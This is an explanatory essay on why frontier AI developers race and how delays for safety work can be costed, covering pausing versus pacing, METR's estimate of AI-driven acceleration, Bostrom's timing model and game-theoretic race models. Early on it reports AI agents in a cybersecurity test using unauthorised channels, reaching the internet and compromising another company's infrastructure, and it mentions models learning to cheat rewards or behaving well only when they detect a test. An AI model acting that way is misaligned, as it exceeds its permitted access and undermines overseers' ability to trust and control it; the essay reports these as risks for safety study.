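# Leaving time for safety: why AGI developers should not race, and how they can slow down

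## What does "leaving time for safety" mean, and where does the idea come from?

Leaving time for safety means that a company building very capable AI delays training or using its next system long enough to test it, protect it from theft and misuse, and correct faults in its behaviour. This is more often proposed than done. Competition makes it hard. Suppose two companies are each about a year from the same goal, and each has tests left to finish. Neither wants to release something dangerous, but each knows that the other may skip some tests, and that whoever arrives first may take most of the customers, the money and the influence over what comes next. So each has a reason to skip tests too, even if the managers at both companies would rather go slowly.

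The goal is usually artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends only on what a system can do, so a system could meet it without being conscious or thinking as people do. The companies with a realistic chance of building AGI are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

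Much of the safety work is alignment, which means making a system behave as its developers and users intend. A system can be very capable and badly aligned. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had gone far beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported in September 2026 that the agents had used unauthorised communication channels, got onto the internet and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company.

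Safety time is the time between having a capability, or being able to train it, and relying on it. A developer can spend that time on testing, security or alignment. How much of its lead this uses up depends on how far it is ahead of the next developer, measured in months or in units of capability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that the gap between American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is usually no longer than six to twelve months, according to the Associated Press report by Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company three months ahead that spends six weeks on extra tests loses about half its lead, unless its rival slows down too.

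Racing means moving faster than one would choose if no rival could get there first. A company with no rivals might still hurry, for instance because it expects its system to help cure diseases, so speed alone does not prove that a company is racing. The opposite policy is now called pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei used the word this way in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and added the condition that outside evaluators should confirm that companies take the time.

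### Where in a model's life a developer can add time

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which the developer runs a very large amount of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. A developer can add time before this stage starts, as Anthropic did on 30 November 2026 when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Unlike later delays, a delay at this point comes before the capability exists, so there are no weights to steal and no finished model that colleagues are impatient to try.

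The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the rewards favour cheating, the model gets better at cheating, so a developer may want time to inspect the practice tasks, which engineers call environments. The developer can pause either RL or pretraining without affecting the other. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), reported that Anthropic was reworking its RL environments and checking large changes to its algorithms before building them into training. These checks included whether people could still monitor the resulting model.

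Testing comes next, though in practice developers test throughout. Extra time allows more tests and lets outsiders run some of them. But testing also carries risks. The agents that reached Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have in order to measure the most they could do. A careful developer may therefore have to delay the tests too, until it trusts the enclosure they run in.

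Once a model has passed enough tests, most developers use it themselves before they sell it. During this stage, called internal deployment, staff give the model coding work, experiments and parts of the research on its own successors. In 2026 Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model for more testing and stronger monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* (2026), which relayed a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu.

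The developer then releases the model in two steps. In a limited release, a small group of customers or testers gets access, sometimes with the most dangerous capabilities switched off, and the developer can prolong this step as long as the testers keep finding problems. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has proposed that developers give even their competitors early access, so that rivals can look for security risks in one another's models. General release opens the model to everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra before general release, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, the Californian television station KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026).

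After general release, a developer can only withdraw a model, and by then customers depend on it. In a 2023 statement on its plans for AGI, OpenAI asked for public standards on when to stop a training run, when to judge a model safe to release, and when to pull a model from use.

### Why a later release leaves internal use untouched

Postponing a model's release reduces only some of its risks. It looks like the natural form of caution to outsiders because they see release dates. Criminals cannot misuse an unreleased model unless someone steals it. But the model may be running inside the company all day, with access to the company's code and computers. If it is badly aligned, it can do damage from there. The Hugging Face break-in involved no public product.

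Using a model internally may also shorten the time before the next one. Ortutay reported that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the change. The estimate covers only one company, and the explanation is a judgement. If both are roughly right, a developer that withholds a new model from customers for three months while using it in the laboratory may end the delay with less time before the next model than it had at the start.

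The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. OpenAI says that the full form is not happening today, while Amodei says that recursive self-improvement is starting to appear across the industry. Both can be true, because a company can automate a growing share of its research long before it automates all of it.

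Under the definition above, safety time ends when the developer begins to rely on the capability. If engineers finish a model and let it write the next model's training code the same day, they have left no safety time for that use, even if the public release comes later.

Two of Anthropic's proposals from November 2026 aim at this gap. One is a fixed waiting period after training, during which the company may not use a new model to make later models more capable. Anthropic set its own waiting period at 14 days, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). That is short, and the rule covers only one kind of internal use. The other is a proposed law that would cover more. According to Mathur's summary, companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model and again before deploying it internally, and regulators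 could block either step.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

People on all sides of this debate use "pause" loosely, and a good deal of disagreement comes from that.

Slowing down means continuing development at a lower rate. Anthropic's postponed run is a borderline example. The company delays pretraining one model but continues research and development on a smaller scale, and gets its next model some weeks later than it otherwise would have.

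To pause is to stop a specified activity temporarily, intending to resume it. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. In a statement that November on superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), OpenAI said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

To stop is to give up an activity with no date for resuming it, so anyone who wants to resume must first make the case. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for this kind of stop in September 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The prohibition could be lifted, but unlike a pause, it has no set end date, and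 its conditions may never be met.

The scope of a pause matters as much as its length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable, but also announced that his company would delay a training run. These positions are consistent because he rejected a halt to the whole field and accepted a delay to one stage of one model's development. To understand a proposed pause, a reader needs to know what exactly would halt and what would start it again.

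### From a book chapter to a demand of the companies themselves

The best-known early account of the problem is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that if several projects are close to building advanced AI and the first to finish gains a great deal, a race dynamic can arise in which every project gives up safety for a better chance of winning. In his model, a team's performance is its capability, which includes luck, minus the amount its precautions slow it down. Suppose one team has a capability of 10 and its precautions reduce its performance by 2, to 8. A less capable team that scores 9 and takes no precautions will then build the system first.

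Bostrom thought that such a race could drive precautions down to the minimum. That is probably too strong. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that the winner has to live with the system it has built, so a team that ignores safety may gain nothing by winning. In many versions of the model, teams therefore still take some precautions, though fewer than they would like. In the same guide, Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, doubted that safety and performance always conflict. Customers may prefer careful firms, and a system that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful at all. OpenAI later took a similar view, writing in its 2023 statement that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If so, some kinds of safety work put a team at less of a disadvantage than Bostrom's model suggests, but testing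 still takes time, even when the results are useful.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised, under certain conditions, to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. By 2023, OpenAI was writing that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and that the most advanced ones might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

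In its open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute quoted this last statement by OpenAI and replied that the time had come. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter collected more than 31,000 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, a large AI institute in Quebec, was among the signatories, as Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The signatories wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general, so the letter's scope was narrower than its reputation suggests.

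Amodei still thinks the request for a six-month pause made little sense at the time. He asks what anybody would have done with the six months, since the models of 2023 could hardly act on their own and researchers could have learned little from them about how a dangerous system might behave. The objection is fair against laboratory research, but weaker against the rest of what the signatories asked for, which didn't require stronger models. They wanted developers and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, with independent auditors to check them, while policymakers built up regulators.

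In 2026 the demand came from inside the industry. After the summer's break-ins, and with AI visibly speeding up AI research, Amodei called on 12 September for the whole field to slow its capability gains. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind voiced support within days, but companies cannot tell from public support what their rivals are doing in private. In its November statement, OpenAI complained that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

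## Why does safety work need reserved time, and how much delay is worth its cost?

Developers already do safety work while they build their models. The usual argument that they should also reserve time for it has four premises. Some of the work cannot begin until the model exists. Researchers have to do some of it in sequence, which limits how much hiring more people can speed it up. Capability work continues in the meantime. And some failures cannot be repaired once a model is in use. If all four are true, a developer without reserved time will repeatedly come to rely on models before it has finished checking them, and one of those models may eventually fail irreparably.

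The argument depends on all four premises. If every failure could be repaired, for instance, a developer could release first and fix problems later, as most software companies do.

### Work that has to wait for the model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) divides safety research into work done before AGI is available and work done after. Before, researchers can study weaker systems and work on theory, but they don't know what design AGI will have. Afterwards, they can run the actual system in a closed environment, look for the conditions under which it fails, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, with weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old rate, and very little after that. He assumes this schedule without measurements, though it is plausible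 that people learn more about a system once they have it.

OpenAI wrote in its November statement on superintelligence that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. A developer in that position cannot assume that the checks it used on its last model will work on the next one, so it needs time to test them. OpenAI published no data with the claim, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder monitoring has become, or for which tasks. The trend also weakens the case for Bostrom's windfall, because researchers will learn less per week from a system they cannot follow.

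Plenty of safety work doesn't require a finished model. For example, engineers can secure the company's computers or inspect practice tasks before training starts. So this premise is mainly a reason to leave time between training a model and relying on it.

Some steps in safety work also have to happen in order. After a tester finds a fault, an engineer changes the training, and the tester then has to retest the model because the change may have caused new faults. A company with twice as many testers finds more faults at once, but the testers still have to wait for each correction before they can test it.

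Outside review adds to the time safety work takes. In its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) published a review on 8 May and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The finding does not mean the risk was high, but people outside the two organisations had to wait until May to learn that the argument was weak.

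### How fast capability work moves

METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is the best evidence that capability work does not wait for safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October and compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the small team studied test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

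METR mainly used an index that Anthropic computes by combining scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) into one number. Since October 2025 this index has grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. After allowing for uncertainty that the interval leaves out, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes were probably more important in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use the models mostly as assistants.

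The figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

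The public also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but it also gives Anthropic a convenient reason to protect its trade secrets.

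METR's staff had not expected this estimate, which counts in its favour. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that they had foreseen no substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He adds that anyone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic has probably sped up, and a doubling is a fair central guess for tasks of this kind, but it would be rash to apply the number to other companies or to work that is harder to grade.

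Even a smaller speed-up would matter to a safety team. McCandlish wrote that the pace of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast but its safety staff don't work any faster, they have half as long to deal with each step in capability.

METR's own review is a good example of the problem. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. METR needed 11 weeks for a single assessment, and Anthropic finished two more models during that time.

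### Failures that nobody can undo

The last premise is the hardest to test, because the failures that worry people most have not happened. Smaller examples are uncontroversial. Thieves who copy a model's weights can keep them, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot take them back. After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the developers could tighten their controls but not undo the intrusions.

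People repaired most of that damage. The further claim that a system could escape control permanently is based on an argument about what more capable models could do, and a reader may reasonably think this unlikely. But even a low probability can justify some delay if the loss would be very large, and the calculation below depends on this.

### Learning by releasing in steps

OpenAI's long-held answer to the argument for waiting is iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models and learning from each one. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights the company was nervous about releasing, a worry he now calls misplaced. He argues that society has to contend with each level of AI capability, understand it and adapt to it, and that nobody can do this in a vacuum. People outside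 the company find uses and abuses that its own testers did not imagine. If a developer keeps its models back for years and then releases a much stronger one, society will have had no practice in adapting.

This is a serious argument for releasing models that cannot do irreparable harm. It is weaker for models that might, since developers could discover the danger only when the disaster happens. Altman accepts this limit and says he does not intend iterative deployment to be OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expects periods when developers will have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

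The method also needs time because users take months to discover what a model can do, and researchers take longer to study the effects. If a company doubles its pace, it must either release twice as often, which leaves half as long to learn from each model, or make the advance between releases twice as large. Public releases may also lag well behind the models in the laboratory, as with Anthropic's three unreleased models.

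Holding a model back for testing creates a difficulty for advocates of safety time, because it widens the gap between what the developer has and what the public knows about. Limited releases and outside evaluators narrow the gap somewhat, but neither gives hospitals, schools or banks much practice with the model. Delaying training avoids this problem because the developer does not yet have a stronger model to withhold, but it also prevents researchers from learning from that model.

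### Using AI to speed up the safety work

If AI can double the speed of capability research, it may do the same for safety research. A developer would then need less reserved time, or could even improve safety by reaching more capable models sooner. Help from the new system is one reason Bostrom gives for his windfall. OpenAI hopes for something similar. The Indian Express quotes its aim of building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance both alignment and deep learning, the technique behind current models.

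How much AI can help depends on the task. An AI system can write test programs, run thousands of trial conversations and sort the results. These tasks resemble the ones on which METR saw the speed-up, because people can quickly check the answers. It is much harder to check whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is in a test. If AI speeds up the easily checked tasks and people still do the rest, those remaining tasks will limit how fast the work goes, and a company may end up with many more test results than its staff can interpret.

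A developer that asks a model to help judge its successor also needs some reason to trust the first model's work. The developer can plant known faults and see whether the model finds them, or have people check a sample of its work, but these precautions take time too. They also become less reliable if models are getting harder to monitor.

Suppose AI doubles the speed of both safety and capability research. The safety team then does two months' work in one month, but the capability team also produces two months' worth of new abilities for it to check, so the safety team is no closer to catching up. To catch up, a developer has to give safety research more AI labour than capability research, or hold capability back while the safety work proceeds. The prospect of automated safety research therefore changes how developers should use reserved time, and perhaps how much they need, but they still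 need some.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Another objection is that capability may jump when a pause ends. While developers hold back from training, chip makers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, and developers can use all of this at once when training resumes. This build-up is usually called an overhang. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to adapt to the stages in between. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) also lists a hardware overhang among the things that could raise the risk from AI.

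The size of the overhang depends on the length of the delay. If, for example, the computing power available to a developer doubled every year, a six-week delay would increase it by about 8% and a two-year delay would quadruple it. The objection is therefore strong against a long moratorium on training that lets chip production continue, but weak against a few weeks of extra tests. A developer can also resume gradually, making each training run somewhat larger than the last and testing in between, although this will be hard if its competitors don't do the same.

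METR's results suggest that better training methods deserve as much attention as chips. Anthropic sped up without any faster growth in computing power. A company that postpones a training run but keeps its researchers and their AI assistants working on more efficient training will start the run with better methods, and may recover much of the lost time. That is good for its investors, but it means the pause delays a given level of capability by less than the length of the pause.

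Bostrom lists other ways a pause can backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If it exempts national security, development may move into secret military programmes. And a pause that people accept as brief may turn into a permanent ban. Most of these risks apply to pauses that governments impose on a whole industry. A single company that delays one model runs little risk of creating a police state or a permanent ban, though it can still delay at the wrong time.

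### What waiting costs people now alive

If advanced AI turns out well, the greatest harm from delay is that its benefits arrive later. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that an aligned superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery may kill the patient, but the disease will kill them without it, and a patient who keeps waiting for a better surgeon may die before the operation.

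In his simplest calculation, he assumes that people now alive have 40 more years on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching it would raise life expectancy only if x were below one third.

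But that choice is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, launching at once is usually best if the starting risk is low. If the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years. In this model, people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because centuries of extra life matter less to them compared with the danger of dying soon. People who expect life after AGI to be much better should wait less.

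When Bostrom includes the windfall, he often finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. If he is right about the windfall, a developer should save its delays for after training, whereas Anthropic's six-week delay comes before it. But his pause works only if the company can resist using a finished, extremely valuable system for anything except tests. That would be difficult for a company that already uses its unreleased models to build the next ones.

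Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and acknowledged that he had left out the perspective that aims to minimise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). The omission is large, because if one also counts everyone who might live in the future, even a very long delay can be worthwhile for a small reduction in the chance of extinction, as Bostrom showed in 2003.

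In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and does not think speed will save him. He worries that the race to superintelligence may kill him before he is 65. So even people who think only of their own survival can disagree about the timing, depending on how likely they think AI is to kill them and how soon they expect it to produce cures.

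In a 2024 model, the economist Charles Jones studied a related trade-off between growth and survival. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Someone who is already comfortable gains little from being twice as rich and has a lot to lose by dying. But if the AI also lengthens lives, the planner should accept much more risk, because extra years keep their value better than extra goods.

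McAleese adds that a delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that a superintelligence might remove, such as engineered diseases. On this view, delay lowers the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with the others combined, and raises it if the danger from AI is small.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a system has a probability p of failing disastrously if the developer releases it today, and that safety work lowers this probability at a steady rate λ, so that after t years it is p·exp(−λt). A failure costs L, and each year of delay costs c. The total expected cost is then:

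p·exp(−λt)·L + c·t

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as it lowers the first term by more than it raises the second. The two effects balance when λ·p·exp(−λt)·L equals c, so the best wait is:

t = (1/λ)·ln(λpL/c)

If λpL is at most c, the developer should not wait. Suppose λ is 0.693 a year, so the risk halves every year. Suppose also that L is 100 and c is 1, so a failure is as bad as a hundred years of delay.

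| Risk if released today | Best wait | Risk at release | Expected cost without waiting | Expected cost with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 years | 1.4% | 10 | 4.2 |
| 2% | 5.7 months | 1.4% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1% | none | 1% | 1 | 1 |

With these numbers, a developer should keep working until the risk is down to about 1.4%, whatever the risk was at the start. Doing so cuts the expected loss by more than half if the risk starts at 10%, but by very little if it starts at 2%.

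Six weeks of safety work removes about 8% of the initial risk, and a year removes half. For the system that starts at 10% risk, six weeks lowers the risk to about 9.2%. That benefit is nearly seven times the loss from the delay, but the best delay is much longer. For the system that starts at 1%, the loss from a six-week delay outweighs the benefit.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, reached a similar rule by weighing the falling risk of release against the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause while it waits. If the risk of release falls by 10% a year and the other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, the best time to release is when the risk of release is about 1%. Binder also noted that a government that fears for its own survival in a war will accept a higher risk than is good for humanity. A new safety technique can therefore make the world more dangerous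 if it lowers the risk enough for that government to go ahead, but not enough for everyone else.

### What the answer depends on

Only the ratio of L to c matters, and people disagree widely about it. Someone who thinks a failure is as bad as a thousand years of delay should wait 2.8 years even if the starting risk is only 1%. Someone who expects AI to end most deaths from disease will set c much higher and wait less. If a rival does not wait, c also has to include the harm the rival's system might do.

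The best wait is longest at an intermediate λ. With a starting risk of 10%, it peaks at about 3.7 years, when safety work halves the risk roughly every two and a half years. If the work goes faster than that, the developer finishes sooner, and if it goes much slower, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his larger model.

Suppose AI speeds up safety research, as some hope, and doubles λ, so that the risk halves every six months. At a starting risk of 10%, the best wait falls from 2.8 years to 1.9. But at 2% it rises from under six months to nearly nine, and at 1% it rises from nothing to almost three months, so faster safety research can make a delay worthwhile when it wasn't before.

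The formula also assumes that the developer knows p, which no developer does. Bostrom has a version without this assumption, in which the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. The developer tests the system each time its work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and riskier systems are more likely to fail. Deciding in advance how to respond to the results then works better than fixing a release date. The developer releases early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. These tests are crude, though, and usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

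The most important assumption is that people spend the time on work that lowers the risk. If the safety staff are waiting for computing power or writing reports that nobody uses, λ is close to zero and the delay has drawbacks but almost no benefit. If they spend only half the time on useful work, λ falls to about 0.35. Six weeks then removes 4% of the risk instead of 8%, and a developer that starts at 2% risk should not wait.

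Some safety work also makes models more capable. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a fund for alignment research and warns that if too much of the money goes to capability work, each extra payment will speed up the race more than it improves safety. Time reserved for safety can be diverted in the same way. An engineer who spends a six-week delay teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably may produce a safer model, a more useful one, or both, and the company has a commercial reason to prioritize usefulness.

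Finally, there may be risks that this kind of work does not reduce. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and he doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough. Suppose, in the example, that half of the 10% risk comes from faults that no available test would reveal. The best wait is then only 1.8 years, because the work can remove less of the risk. A developer that follows the formula will then release a system with a risk of more than 6%.

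## Why would developers who fear an accident still race?

The best delay calculated above assumes that a developer can wait without losing its place. With a rival, each developer must also consider what happens if it waits and the other doesn't. Game theorists analyze such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Another set of choices may leave everyone better off, but no player has a reason to change alone.

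### How a narrow lead limits safety

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). As in Bostrom's account, precautions count against a team. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins. The winner's system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

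Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the strongest team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing any safety level below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

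s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is greater than 1. The runner-up would undercut a safer choice, and a less safe one would add risk needlessly, since the leader is already winning.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's system is only 30% safe. If the leader tried for 50%, the runner-up could win with a system just under 20% safe, and would prefer that small chance of success to a defeat it values at zero. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the leader's system can be 60% safe. With e = 0.25, it can be completely safe, because the runner-up would rather lose to a safe rival than win with a system that fails 30% of the time. The runner-up builds nothing in any of these cases, and the leader gives up safety only because the runner-up could overtake it.

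If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the gap between the top two of n teams averages 1/(n + 1). When e = 1, the winner's safety has the same average, so the risk of disaster is n/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

These percentages are not forecasts. They assume that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that complete safety lowers a team's score by as much as the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams. If a team without precautions instead caused a disaster only 10% of the time, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5 would choose 30% safety instead of 60%, because the runner-up would have less to fear from cutting its own precautions. The risk of disaster would be 7%, compared with 40% in the original version. Developers who think an accident is unlikely will therefore take fewer precautions in a race,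 even if they would hate to cause one.

### How bad it is to lose

Enmity is a ratio. It compares how much a team loses when a rival succeeds with how much it loses in a disaster. The worse the disaster, the lower e should be, even if the team dislikes its rivals as much as before. The risk is very sensitive to this, as the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives for capabilities between 0 and 1:

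| Enmity e | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.5% |

The last row probably fits a company that would lose some market share if a rival won and believes that a disaster would kill everybody. At 1%, such a company hardly races. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same point about governments, which would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and gives two reasons they may prefer a rival's success to a disaster. Being first may bring little advantage, or the disaster may damage the economy that every company depends on.

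Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, is a historical example of very low enmity. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts that when the project's physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Compton at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity. He later settled on a maximum acceptable chance of about three in a million. Polborn calls the precision of that limit a fantasy, since the main danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. But if Compton could prefer Nazi rule to a small risk of extinction, it is hard to see why the head of an AI company should think a competitor's success nearly as bad as extinction.

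The model explains why developers would risk a survivable accident better than it explains why they would risk extinction. Suppose the worst possible accident would bankrupt the company responsible. If losing the race would also bankrupt it, e is 1, and the company has a strong reason to cut its precautions. To explain why people would race towards extinction, one has to add that they think it unlikely, or that they see a rival's victory as almost as terrible. Governments may well see a rival's victory that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

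### When it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens if teams know less. In one version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In another, no team knows even its own. This could happen because a laboratory may know how many researchers and chips it has without knowing how hard AGI is to build.

The answer depends on how much capability matters compared with safety. Armstrong and colleagues express this with a number µ. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, while safety still runs from 0 to 1, so a large µ means that a team gains little by cutting precautions. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

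| µ | e | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everybody's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that doesn't know how strong it is can't tell whether cutting its precautions will change the result, and if it would have won anyway, cutting them adds risk for no gain. Without this information, every team chooses the same safety level, µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

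A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e(n − 1)), again up to 1, so stronger teams are more careful. The race is then dangerous only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. When everybody's capability is known, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, and two strong teams can easily be close. Full information is therefore worse in the second and third rows. The last row is an exception because, with low µ and low enmity, most teams are weak enough to cut their precautions if they don't know the others' capabilities, while a team that knows it is well behind may prefer to let the leader win.

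The finding that information is dangerous also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model two states compete, and a state with performance k₁ beats a state with performance k₂ with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. If a state is ahead by 0.3, it wins 57% of the time when m is 1, and 95% of the time when m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when m is high. If the states learn that they are far apart, they compete less. If they learn that they are close, they cut their precautions, but this does much less harm when a small lead doesn't settle the race.

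Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In his case, ignorance of a rival's weakness encouraged the race.

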